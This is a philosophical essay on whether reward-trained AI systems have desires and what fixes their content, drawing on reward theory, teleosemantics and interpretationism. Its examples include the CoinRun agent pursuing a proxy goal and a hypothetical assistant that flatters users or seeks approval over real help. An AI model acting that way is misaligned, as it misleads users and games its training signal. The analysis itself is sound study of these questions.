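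According to Haas, the reward in machine learning comes from outside the system because a researcher has designed it, whereas an animal has to assign rewards to its own observations, such as the taste of an apple, because nothing in its environment awards it points. The reward theory assumes the animal's situation when it describes an organism as using its own representations.

Suppose Juan's reward system has stopped working and a surgeon operates it by remote control. She watches the dance and sends a learning signal whenever she sees his partner smile. Juan's steps improve just as before, though he may never notice a smile. According to the reward theory, these lessons give us no reason to think that Juan wants his partner to smile, because the learning is driven by the surgeon's perception of the smile rather than his own.

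The CoinRun agent is in Juan's position in this story, and the game's program is in the surgeon's. If we apply the theory to the agent alone, it doesn't desire the coin, the wall or the points, because none of its representations determined when the reward arrived. We could instead treat the agent, the game's scorer and the training algorithm as a single system. This system uses a representation of touching the coin to drive learning, so according to the theory it desires the coin. But then we attribute a desire for the coin to the system even though the agent, the only part of it that moves through the game, runs past coins.

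The same choice comes up with an assistant. If a rater scores its replies, the rater's judgment drives the learning, and if a reward model scores them, the reward model's internal states do. The assistant's own representations affect the score only indirectly, by helping to produce the reply being graded. We can say that the assistant and its grader together desire whatever the grader represents, or that the assistant alone has no desires of this kind. The first option doesn't tell us what the assistant wants without its grader, which is what matters once the assistant is in use.

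Deployment makes the problem worse. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, no representation in the policy would produce a learning signal, so the organisation that Schroeder identifies with desire is missing. Yet the policy still writes replies and code. This undermines the main argument for applying the theory to such a system. Schroeder argues that desire is a natural kind, something whose underlying nature we have to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. He holds that in people the reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and habits of attention that we associate with desire. Part of the evidence is that people with the most severe Parkinson's disease, whose reward systems have largely stopped working, lose the ability to act voluntarily. Tan adds that their beliefs about what is best to do don't restore it. A deployed policy acts without a reward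 system, so its actions must have a different kind of cause from the one Schroeder found in the brain.

One could conclude that deployed policies have no desires, or one could locate desire elsewhere in the learning process, as Atheist Ethicist does for people. On that proposal, a desire that P is a state that gives P a certain importance, and learning strengthens or weakens this state rather than being set off by it. A policy with fixed weights could keep such desires. But we could no longer infer their content from whatever drove the reward, and would have to look at what the policy does and how it works inside.

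### A polite smile and a flattering reply

Suppose an assistant's own representations did drive its learning, for example because it judged each exchange as it ended and its training depended on that judgment. We would then know whose representations matter, but we would still be unsure what they represent.

Juan's case already raises this problem. He treads on his partner's foot, and she smiles out of politeness. When he sees the smile, his reward system produces a positive signal. The learning is the same whether he wants her approval or a smile. But if he wants her approval, he has made a mistake and his desire only seems to be satisfied, while if he wants a smile, he has got one.

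Suppose the assistant flatters a user about a bad business plan, the user is delighted, and an internal state, E, sets off the learning. If E represents that the assistant has helped, E is wrong, and the assistant wants to help but has mistaken a flattering reply for a helpful one. If E represents that the user approves, E is right, and the assistant wanted approval and got it. Both descriptions fit the reward theory, because in both, representations of the thing desired drive the learning.

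To choose between them, the theory needs an independent account of what makes E a representation of help and not of approval. Schroeder accepts that desires get their contents from other capacities. In Pober's account of his view, these are the capacities that let us perceive and believe things, so we can desire exactly what we can represent in perception or belief.

This account of content must allow for error. If E simply represented whatever triggers it, it would represent something like "help or convincing flattery", and the assistant could never mistake one for the other. Correlation also can't determine what E represents, because a state can correlate with several things. Lockery and Stich point out that a wide tree ring indicates a year of vigorous growth, but in a dry region it also indicates a wet year. Similarly, E correlates with both help and approval. Dretske's solution is that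 a state represents only what it has the *function* of indicating, which requires an account of where such functions come from.

Some facts would count as evidence even without a complete account. Suppose the assistant learns that the flattered user has lost money on the plan but is still grateful for the advice. If such news reliably stops E from occurring, that favours the view that the assistant wants to help. If E keeps occurring as long as the user is grateful, that favours the view that it wants approval. The evidence isn't decisive, because E might also stop in an assistant that wants approval but expects the user's gratitude to run out.

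### Marge, Homer and expected reward

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks they are wrong to tie desire to the reward a person receives. Pober ties it instead to the reward that the person's reward system expects.

Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Pober argues that, on the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along because her reward system was already disposed to respond to them as a reward, while Homer did not want the Milky Way because his reward system was not disposed to respond to it that way.

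Arpaly and Schroeder can soften this by redescribing what Marge and Homer wanted. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober grants that these replies are coherent, but they show how much freedom the theory allows in describing what someone wants. It is more natural to say that Marge came to want frog legs at the party and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it.

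The revised theory gives these more natural verdicts. To desire that P is to expect P to be rewarding, where the expectation belongs to the reward system and need not be a belief. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of such an expectation. Pober illustrates this with a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light instead. According to Pober, a monkey counts as wanting juice because its reward system is set up to respond to signs of juice. It doesn't thereby want the light, which matters only as a sign.

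Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move us to act before we have what we want, but received reward changes only when we get it. Expected reward rises as soon as we see that something good is available, so it can motivate us in time. The argument seems right about the momentary urge to act, but it is less clear that it settles what a lasting desire is. Pober compares a lasting desire to a light bulb and the urge to the same bulb switched on, and concludes that both must belong to the same part of the system. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that a lasting desire produces urges indirectly, through the effect of received rewards on expectations.

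They also object that an expectation is a prediction, and predictions are true or false while desires are neither. Pober replies that beliefs and desires can have the same sort of content and differ only in what we ought to do when the world doesn't match them, which is to revise the belief but try to satisfy the desire.

For trained systems, the choice between the two theories matters most when expectations are wrong. An assistant might have a built-in predictor of its own reward. If the predictor predicts a reward for flattery, which in fact earns nothing, the assistant is like Homer, and wants to flatter on the revised theory but not on the original one. If blunt corrections would earn a high reward but the predictor predicts none, the assistant is like Marge before the party. Addiction has the same structure because, as Pober describes it, an addict's reward system persistently overestimates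 how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the resulting extra motivation as something added to the desire, while Pober treats it as part of the desire.

The revision also lets the theory use the reward predictions of the CoinRun agent's own critic, which were highest just before the end wall. On Pober's theory, this doesn't show that the agent desires the wall, since the wall might only be a sign, like the monkeys' light. The game rewarded the coin, but Pober requires an actual association inside the system between the sign and what it is a sign of, and the agent's network may not have registered the coin. If it didn't, the theory doesn't identify anything definite that the agent desires. Haas's rival theory is more permissive. It counts a system as desiring whatever it assigns reward or expected value to, as a means or as an end, so it implies that the agent wants to be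 near the wall.

Yet when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going. The critic's predictions were used to train the agent but not to choose its moves. Pober's timing argument assumes that expected reward is what gets us to act, so it gives us little reason to look for this agent's desires in its critic.

### Objections about content

Many philosophers doubt that learning alone could determine what a desire is for. If the reward theory is right, a creature could want sunny days without feeling any better when the sun comes out or being disposed to do anything to bring sunshine about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bratman, Brook and Latham for versions of this criticism. These critics could add that if such a creature always sought the shade, we would say that it wanted shade, whatever drove its learning.

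The encyclopedia's reply is that our everyday idea of desire may not settle what desires are. We could reject all constraints from that idea, or accept that we have always used "desire" for a natural kind that might lack its familiar effects in unusual cases. This reply is reasonable for humans, because learning, feeling and action normally go together in us and the strange cases stay hypothetical. But learning and action regularly diverge in reward-trained machines, such as the CoinRun agent, which resembles the creature that seeks the shade.

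Ludwig raises a different problem for Dretske, mainly about beliefs, but holds that similar points apply to desires. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might do nothing, insult you back, or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. A desire therefore can't just be a tendency to link one internal state with one movement. It would have to give each state a flexible role suited to what the state is about, which may be something far away. But reinforcement responds only to what reaches the organism's senses, so it is hard to see how reinforcement could produce a desire for anything more distant, such as another person's welfare.

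In Schroeder's version, the reward system responds to representations, so the theory can count the smile Juan perceives across the room as what he desires, rather than the light on his retina that causes the perception. This doesn't work for a policy with an outside grader, because the training algorithm receives a number that isn't the policy's representation of anything.

A last worry is that Schroeder's theory moves the objects of desire from things in the world to states of the body. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that by the end of *Three Faces of Desire* even the desire for food counts as merely instrumental, because it comes and goes with appetite. What we want for its own sake is for blood sugar, salt and the like to stay near certain levels. The reviewer finds it implausible that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only this for its own sake. Schroeder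 could reply, as he does elsewhere, that we are often wrong about what we want. But if the child's real desire is for a certain level of blood sugar, then an assistant that appears to want to help might really want some quantity closer to its reward signal. Even so, the theory does not make the signal itself the object of desire, since a level of blood sugar is not a dopamine signal.

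## Content fixed by function: what a desire was selected to bring about

The reward theory needs a separate account of what makes a state represent help rather than approval. Teleosemantics is an attempt to provide one. On this view, a state's content depends on its function, and a thing's function is the effect for which selection preserved things of its type. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has this function, because functions depend on past selection. A state can likewise fail to perform its function, which is how teleosemantics allows for false beliefs and unsatisfied desires.

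The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compares several versions of the view. Ruth Millikan bases a signal's content on how its receivers use it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers only when there really was danger, so the slap means danger. David Papineau starts with desires, and holds that a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing. On his account, a belief is true under the conditions in which acting on it would satisfy the desires behind the action. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief they act on is true if the fridge has food in it. Karen Neander bases content on causes, at least for perception. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state in response to red things, that state represents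 red.

### The frog and the fly

The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are often flies, and so food. Some state in the frog's brain links seeing such a thing to shooting out the tongue. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists three plausible contents for this state: that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing. If the frog snaps at a passing air-gun pellet, it has made a mistake if the state represents flies or food, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving things.

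By catching small, dark, moving things, past frogs caught flies and so got food. Each of these facts helps explain why they left descendants, so it is hard to see how natural selection could single out one of the three as the content. Millikan argues that the content is food, because only food benefited the system that catches prey. Neander argues that it is a small, dark, moving thing, because frogs' eyes can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) argues that it is a flying insect.

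Critics object that the reasoning behind these answers tends to support other contents equally well. If the content is food because food benefited past frogs, it could just as well be unpoisoned food with no crow standing nearby. Similarly, if the content is whatever the eyes respond to, it could be the pattern of light on the retina. Both Millikan and Neander have added conditions to rule out such alternatives, but philosophers disagree about whether those conditions work.

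Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* uses a simple model to show why counting past successes doesn't help determine what a detector represents. An imaginary creature, Democritus, eats every orange, round thing it finds. Most of these are peaches, which are good for it, but occasionally it eats something else. Those other meals are false alarms if its detector is for peaches, but hits if it is for orange, round things. Changing the description reclassifies the effects of these meals, but the detector's total contribution to survival stays the same. Selection depends on the total, so it can't favour one description over the other.

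### From perception to desire

Desires raise the same problem, except that the candidates are now successive effects of the desire. Our liking for sweet things presumably led our ancestors to eat ripe fruit, which tasted sweet, gave them energy and so helped them survive and have children. The desire could therefore be for a sweet taste, for nutrition or for reproductive fitness. Diet cola provides the taste without the nutrition, while cake provides both but doesn't increase the reproductive fitness of someone who can't have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar chain for the desire for food, which leads to bodily movements, eating, the uptake of nutrients and finally fitness. Arguably, the desire has the function of producing all of these effects.

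Most of us would say that someone who craves something sweet and enjoys a diet cola got what they wanted. But selection would probably not have favoured a sweet tooth if sweet foods had been no more nourishing than others, so the craving's evolutionary history supports the view that it is a desire for nutrition at least as well as the view that it is a desire for a sweet taste.

### Learning as selection

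Genetic selection did not produce specific desires such as wanting a new phone, so teleosemantics needs other ways for states to acquire functions. Learning is one of them, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies this idea to trained systems. Although natural selection acts on a population and learning acts on a single system, in both, features affect an environment, and feedback from the environment determines which features persist. In a neural network, these features are combinations of weights. If training preserved a combination because it had a certain effect, the combination has the function of producing that effect.

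Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, and we wouldn't say that the leak's function is to poison people. Learning is a more plausible source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build complex systems that produce an outcome reliably.

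This approach handles deployment better than the reward theory does, because a policy with fixed weights still has the same training history and so keeps the functions it acquired.

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network trained on labelled pictures, has the function of classifying images. But it has no goals, because its answer for one picture doesn't affect which picture it sees next. According to Butlin, a system has goals only if its outputs affect its later inputs and its learning takes this into account, so that it learns to do things that lead to better results later. A network that only learned to copy the moves of a game-playing system with goals would have none itself, even if it played just as well.

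A chat assistant trained by reinforcement learning is a less clear case. If we count a whole reply as one action, its training looks like a series of unconnected choices, which is not enough for goals on Butlin's account. The training does seem to be enough if we count each word as an action, because each word becomes part of the input for the next and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

When a system has goals, Butlin explains its actions by their contribution to greater reward. Butlin means this as a standard for evaluating what the system does, not as a claim that the system wants reward, and says that the account is not about what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

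In training, the CoinRun agent earned reward for running right because doing so led to the coin, so touching the coin explains why training reinforced running right. On a teleosemantic view like Millikan's, the agent might therefore want the coin even while it runs past one.

Paul Pietroski raised a similar case as an objection to Millikan. The kimu are imaginary creatures with a mutation that attracts them to red things. At dawn they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favours the mutation only because of the snorf, so Millikan's theory implies that the relevant state in a kimu's brain represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to get to a red flag.

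Millikan accepts this result. Papineau finds it reasonable as long as the state only triggers this one behaviour. If the kimu also used what they saw to find apples or avoid blood, the state might well represent red. By the same reasoning, whether the CoinRun agent wants the coin may depend on what else it uses the same internal state for.

### A thousand episodes

In a hypothetical example, an assistant advises people on how to repair their printers. In 1,000 training episodes, its advice comes from an internal state, D. Each user tries the advice, then clicks a button to approve of it (reward 1) or disapprove (reward 0). Some users approve of useless advice because the printer happens to work for an hour, and some disapprove of good advice because they find the assistant rude.

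| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Did not help | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Approval predicts reward perfectly. Help predicts it less well, since users rewarded about 95% of the replies that helped and 60% of those that didn't. Among the approved replies, whether the advice had helped made no difference to the reward. One might conclude that training reinforced D because it led to approval, and that help played no part.

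But whether training strengthens a state depends on how its rewards compare with the algorithm's prediction. Suppose that before D developed, the assistant gave plausible advice that never worked, and users approved of 60% of it. The algorithm then predicted an average reward of 0.6, but D earned 0.9. If none of D's advice had worked either, users would presumably have approved of only 60% of it, and training would not have strengthened D. So D earned more reward than its rival because it helped people, and their approval explains how that help led to reward.

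We can also check Martínez's point about relabelling. Whether we sort the episodes by help or by approval, the average reward is the same:

$$0.85\times\frac{810}{850}+0.15\times\frac{90}{150}=0.9,\qquad 0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9.$$

If hired raters instead scored the advice before anyone tried it, any help users got would come too late to affect the reward, so it could not explain why training reinforced D. The explanation would have to be something the raters could check, such as whether the advice was sound. Teleosemantics would then support the view that the assistant wants to give sound advice, but not that it wants users to get help.

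### The screening-off argument

One could argue that neither help nor approval is what the assistant wants, because training responds only to reward:

1. A trained desire is for whatever effect explains why training reinforced it.
2. Once we know the reward for a reply, nothing else that the reply brought about makes a difference to the update.
3. If an effect makes a difference to the update only by changing the reward, then the reward explains the reinforcement and the other effect doesn't.
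4. So every trained desire is for reward.

In statistical terms, reward screens off help from the update. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward, $h$ whether the reply helped and $\Delta$ the change in the weights. Then

$$P(\Delta\mid x,y,r,h)=P(\Delta\mid x,y,r).$$

This is true by design when training gives each reply a single reward. It needs a qualification for agents that act over many steps. Butlin explains Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the algorithm adjusts this estimate in proportion to

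$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The new situation matters as well as the reward, so training can reinforce an action that earns nothing itself but leads somewhere promising. Still, the agent learned from earlier rewards which situations are promising, so a defender of the argument could restate the premise to cover the whole history of rewards.

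The third premise is the weak one. If a dropped cigarette burns down a barn, it does so only by setting fire to the hay. Once we know that the hay was alight, the cigarette makes no further difference, but it still explains why the barn burned down. Similarly, help can explain why training reinforced D even though help made a difference only through the reward.

The premise doesn't even support the conclusion that D is a desire for reward. Reward affects the finished policy only by changing its weights, so given those changes, the reward makes no further difference. If only the last cause in the sequence explained anything, D would be a desire for a certain change in the network's weights.

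If the argument about training were sound, a parallel argument would show that every evolved desire is a desire for fitness, including a parent's wish for their child to be happy. Drinking, keeping warm and protecting its young affect how common an animal's genes are in the next generation only by affecting how many copies the animal passes on. Thirst would then be a desire for fitness and not for water, but a thirsty person who can't have children still gets what they want when they drink water.

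One could reply that animals have no concept of fitness, while a language model has read about reward and can represent it. That may be a reason to think that a language model *could* want reward. But it is separate from the screening-off argument, which doesn't depend on what the system can represent and would apply equally to the simplest maze agent.

### What each state contributes

Papineau tries to avoid the conclusion that every desire is for fitness by appealing to specific functions, an idea he takes from Neander. When we divide a system into components, without dividing those components any further, the specific function of each is the most immediate effect it should produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping also helps deliver oxygen, but if the lungs fail, the oxygen may not arrive even though the heart is working perfectly. Similarly, a desire for water has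 fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if a stomach problem prevents the water from doing any good.

This reply also counts against the conclusion that every trained desire is for reward. The reward for a piece of printer advice depends on the user's judgment and on the software that records the click. If the software fails, D may still have fully performed its specific function.

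But the reply doesn't show that D is a desire to help, because help depends on whether the user follows the advice. D's most immediate effect is on the reply. Its specific function may be to put a workable repair into the reply, or perhaps only to produce the wording that workable repairs usually have. In the second case, D would be a desire for a proxy feature.

Bergman also asks why the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system should be to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous ones, given that no other system in the frog has the job of avoiding poison. The same question applies to D. If D also sets the tone of the replies, and nothing else in the network does, its specific function might be to produce advice that is both sound and pleasing.

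The answer depends on how the network divides into components, which is much less obvious than how a body divides into organs. Some components might have functions close to what the screening-off argument predicts. For example, training might strengthen a part of the network that predicts how a grader will score a draft and changes the draft to raise the score. That part's specific function would be to produce replies the grader would score highly, which is closer to winning approval than to helping.

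### Looking for what holds the candidates together

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga proposes that a representation's content is the candidate that best explains why the other candidates occur together. One measure of a good explanation is how many of the other candidates it explains. For example, dragonflies have neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide them to their prey. Suppose for simplicity that they eat only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the target is both small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious, so on this view the neurons represent mosquitoes.

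Artiga warns that this account may need modifying for desires, but we can sketch how it would apply to D. The soundness of the advice explains why it helped the user, why the user approved and why the reward was high. The help explains only the approval and the reward, the approval explains only the reward, and the reward explains none of the others. By this measure, D is a desire to give sound advice, because soundness explains the most.

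A different training history could lead to a different answer. If most of the approval came from flattery, and the flattering replies rarely helped, then flattery would best explain the approval and the reward. Help would not be a candidate, because it would not usually occur with flattery, approval and reward.

Martínez suggests that the content is the natural kind that explains why the candidates occur together. The orange, round things near Democritus are reliably nutritious because peaches grow into trees that produce more peaches, so on this view Democritus's detector represents peaches. Artiga objects that a creature can represent things that aren't natural kinds. This objection is serious when the proposal is applied to assistants, because sound advice, approval and reward occur together only as long as the developers keep a particular grading system. If a natural kind does connect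 them, it may be something like "a good answer by the standards of this system", which doesn't separate help from approval.

### Accepting several contents

Philosophers who agree about how the frog works still disagree about what its state represents, and they can't settle the matter by intuition because their intuitions differ. Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the state has several contents at once, so we should stop looking for a single one. This doesn't mean it could represent anything. Nobody thinks it represents distant helicopters, which played no part in the success of the frog's ancestors. Bergman compares this to the vagueness of the word "bald", which has no exact boundary but would be wrong for someone with a full head of hair.

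Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but still defends the idea of multiple contents. A theory that allows them has to pass the same tests as any other theory of content. It should account for the contents we ordinarily attribute and serve content's usual purposes, such as making sense of behaviour and allowing for error.

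Bergman's 2021 paper leaves desires aside, but if we extend the view to D, then sound advice, help, approval and reward could all be contents of D. When a user is delighted with a useless repair, D would be satisfied with respect to approval but not help, and there would be no answer as to which of the two the assistant really wanted.

Even so, the assistant will do something definite when helping and winning approval require different actions. Suppose the developers train two assistants from different random starting weights, and both have exactly the record in the table. Later, each could win approval with a repair that it knows to be useless, but only one makes the repair. If the content of a desire depended only on which effects earned reward in training, both assistants would have the same desires, and those desires could not explain why they acted differently.

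A defender of teleosemantics could say that one of the two is malfunctioning, but we can't tell which from the record. Bergman's better option is that states involved in inference can have more definite contents than the frog's. An assistant that reasons separately about whether the printer works and whether the user is happy might have a definite desire for one and not the other. To find out which, we would have to study how it reasons and what it does, as well as what earned it reward.

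## Content fixed by behaviour and by internal representation

When two printer assistants with the same training record make different choices, the natural explanation is that they now want different things. Two groups of theories allow this because they define wants by the present system rather than its history. On action-based and interpretationist views, a system's wants are those that make the best sense of what it does and would do. On representationalist views, a system wants whatever is represented by the internal state that guides its choices.

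### Desire as a pattern in choices

On the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Similarly, an assistant that opens every reply with a compliment out of habit would want to give compliments. A common improvement adds beliefs, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. An assistant that compliments users because it wants to please them will stop when it learns that a user hates compliments, whereas one that does it only out of habit may well carry on.

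Some odd cases remain, such as Dennis Stampe's tennis player, who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault and then, out of nerves, serves that way. One could exclude this case by requiring that a desire have the *function* of producing the action, but a thing's function usually depends on its history. A theory that uses only present facts could instead require flexibility. By that test, the player doesn't want to double-fault, because they wouldn't look for another way to do it if that serve were impossible.

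Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together to explain behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a system's desires, on this view, as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The system's internal workings and training don't directly matter. By this standard, the CoinRun agent wants to keep going right, even though it was rewarded only for reaching the coin.

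Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* describes a case in which the theories agree. Researchers built simulated characters by connecting a language model to text files that record each character's goals, plans and memories. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character visited every resident of its simulated town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. This behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the party, and a sentence about the party in the character's file helped cause it. But a trained assistant has no file in which a designer has written what training made it want.

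To find out what the printer assistant wants, we need choices in which help, approval and reward come apart. Two are enough, provided that the assistant knows the facts:

- A printer needs a slow, dull repair. The user would carry it out but resent the advice, and would love a quick trick that does nothing.
- For one user, a software fault has swapped the buttons, so that disapproval earns a reward of 1 and approval earns 0. Two replies would fix the printer equally well, but the user would like one and dislike the other.

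An assistant that wants to help recommends the repair in the first case and has no preference in the second. If it wants approval, it recommends the trick in the first case and writes the reply the user would like in the second. If it wants reward, it also recommends the trick, but it writes the reply the user would dislike. On an action-based view, the content of a desire depends on what the assistant *would* do, so there can be a fact about what it wants even if these cases never happen and everything it has done fits all three descriptions.

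### When there is no settled disposition

The assistant would respond in some definite way to any one wording of the first case, but a desire has to show up across many wordings. Suppose we describe the case in 20 ways that differ only in details such as the user's greeting. If the assistant recommends the repair 19 times, it has a fairly settled preference for helping. If it does so only 11 times, and a change of greeting is enough to reverse its choice, its dispositions don't favour help over approval.

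An assistant rewarded for replies that both help and please may want to give replies that do both, with no fact about which matters more to it. On an action-based view, its preference is indeterminate rather than hidden if it favours neither in any case that separates help from approval. This would be unsurprising, because training never required the assistant to choose. Developers could not discover its preference by rewarding one answer, since doing so might create a preference that wasn't there before.

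Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies.

One view is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so that an agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", which belong to conversation threads and not to the underlying model. If so, an assistant may want different things in different conversations, even though they all use the same weights.

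The other reply is that the instability is only apparent, because the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. This would explain why a model tells two users opposite things, but it could also explain almost any other difference between two conversations. To support the hypothesis, we would need cases like the useless trick, in which wanting to please predicts a specific choice that wanting to help does not.

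Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. Coding agents break a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which looks like a desire to satisfy the user's specification. But their goals come from the user's prompt, they typically start each session without memories, and their behaviour reflects a mix of pretraining, later training and instructions. The point about memory doesn't apply to agents like the party planner, which store their memories in files. Goals that come from prompts don't rule out a desire either, because an agent that takes on whatever goal a user gives it might want to do what users ask. Its desire to fix a particular bug would then be a realizer desire.

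### Why choices alone are not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire. To desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Because each definition depends on the other, different combinations of beliefs and desires can often explain the same behaviour. If the assistant recommends the slow repair, it may want to help, or it may want approval and believe that the user would see through the trick.

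Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. Here $R$ stands for what the agent wants, not for the signal in its training. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. A description fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the description fit, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$.

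Less trivial planners lead to the same problem. Suppose the assistant always recommends a sound repair when it could have recommended a useless one. Both rows of this table fit:

| What the assistant wants | Value of sound repair | Value of useless repair | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Sound repair |
| Not to help | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Sound repair |

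In general, if $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Therefore, whenever an agent's behaviour can be explained by saying that it wants something and is good at getting it, the same behaviour can also be explained by saying that it wants the opposite and is exactly as bad at getting that. Watching the assistant in more situations doesn't help, because both explanations will fit what it does there too.

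Even if we know how the agent chooses, its behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential, a number $\Phi(s)$ that we can assign freely to each situation (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the policy unchanged. For an agent walking to a coin, this could amount to a bonus for each step towards the coin and a penalty for each step away. We can't tell from its route whether it cares only about the coin or about making progress as well. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing ideal agents in enough environments with different dynamics can resolve ambiguities like this, but the ambiguity about the planner can remain however many environments we use.

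Preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the second row of the table, even though that row seems perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and by this measure the second row is hardly more complex than the first, since it only adds two minus signs. Some of the simplest descriptions are also useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy, or that it wants to do exactly what it does in each situation. A realistic description of a person is longer. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for a bottle of wine, and why it has a larger effect on what they will pay for chocolate. The claim that realistic descriptions are longer is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable description, but the comparison between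 the two rows doesn't depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't derive these assumptions from observing behaviour. Interpretationists can accept this, because they build rationality into the definition of belief and desire. They can reject the second row because an agent that reliably chooses what it wants least isn't rational. But an assistant that wants approval and believes that users approve only of sound repairs is perfectly rational, so they need a different reason to reject that description.

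More tests can make that description less plausible. Suppose the assistant still recommends the repair after reading a hundred reports of delighted users who tried the trick. Under that description, it ignores strong evidence about approval but handles evidence about printers well. We can reasonably reject the description only if we assume that the assistant's beliefs mostly respond to evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* takes a more cautious approach and examines which actions remain possible given everything that an agent might believe.

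*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through grids towards a goal square. In some grids, a key opened a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model might have had a slight desire for keys or believed that the key could be useful. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which fits either explanation.

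They then tried to measure the model's beliefs directly by training a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from the model representing the grid incorrectly rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is modest, though, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good, so many mistakes would look right by chance even in an incorrect reconstruction.

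### The state that guides the choice

Representationalists hope that evidence about a system's internal states can show what it wants when evidence about its choices can't. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts two older projects for working out what someone believes and wants. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, while David Lewis's could use every physical fact about the person. Lewis's version was never practical for human brains, but researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network.

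Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. In their main example, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Using probes, the researchers could then predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers describes how researchers also changed the activity for a square from "black" to "white", and the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. The network was therefore using this information to choose its moves.

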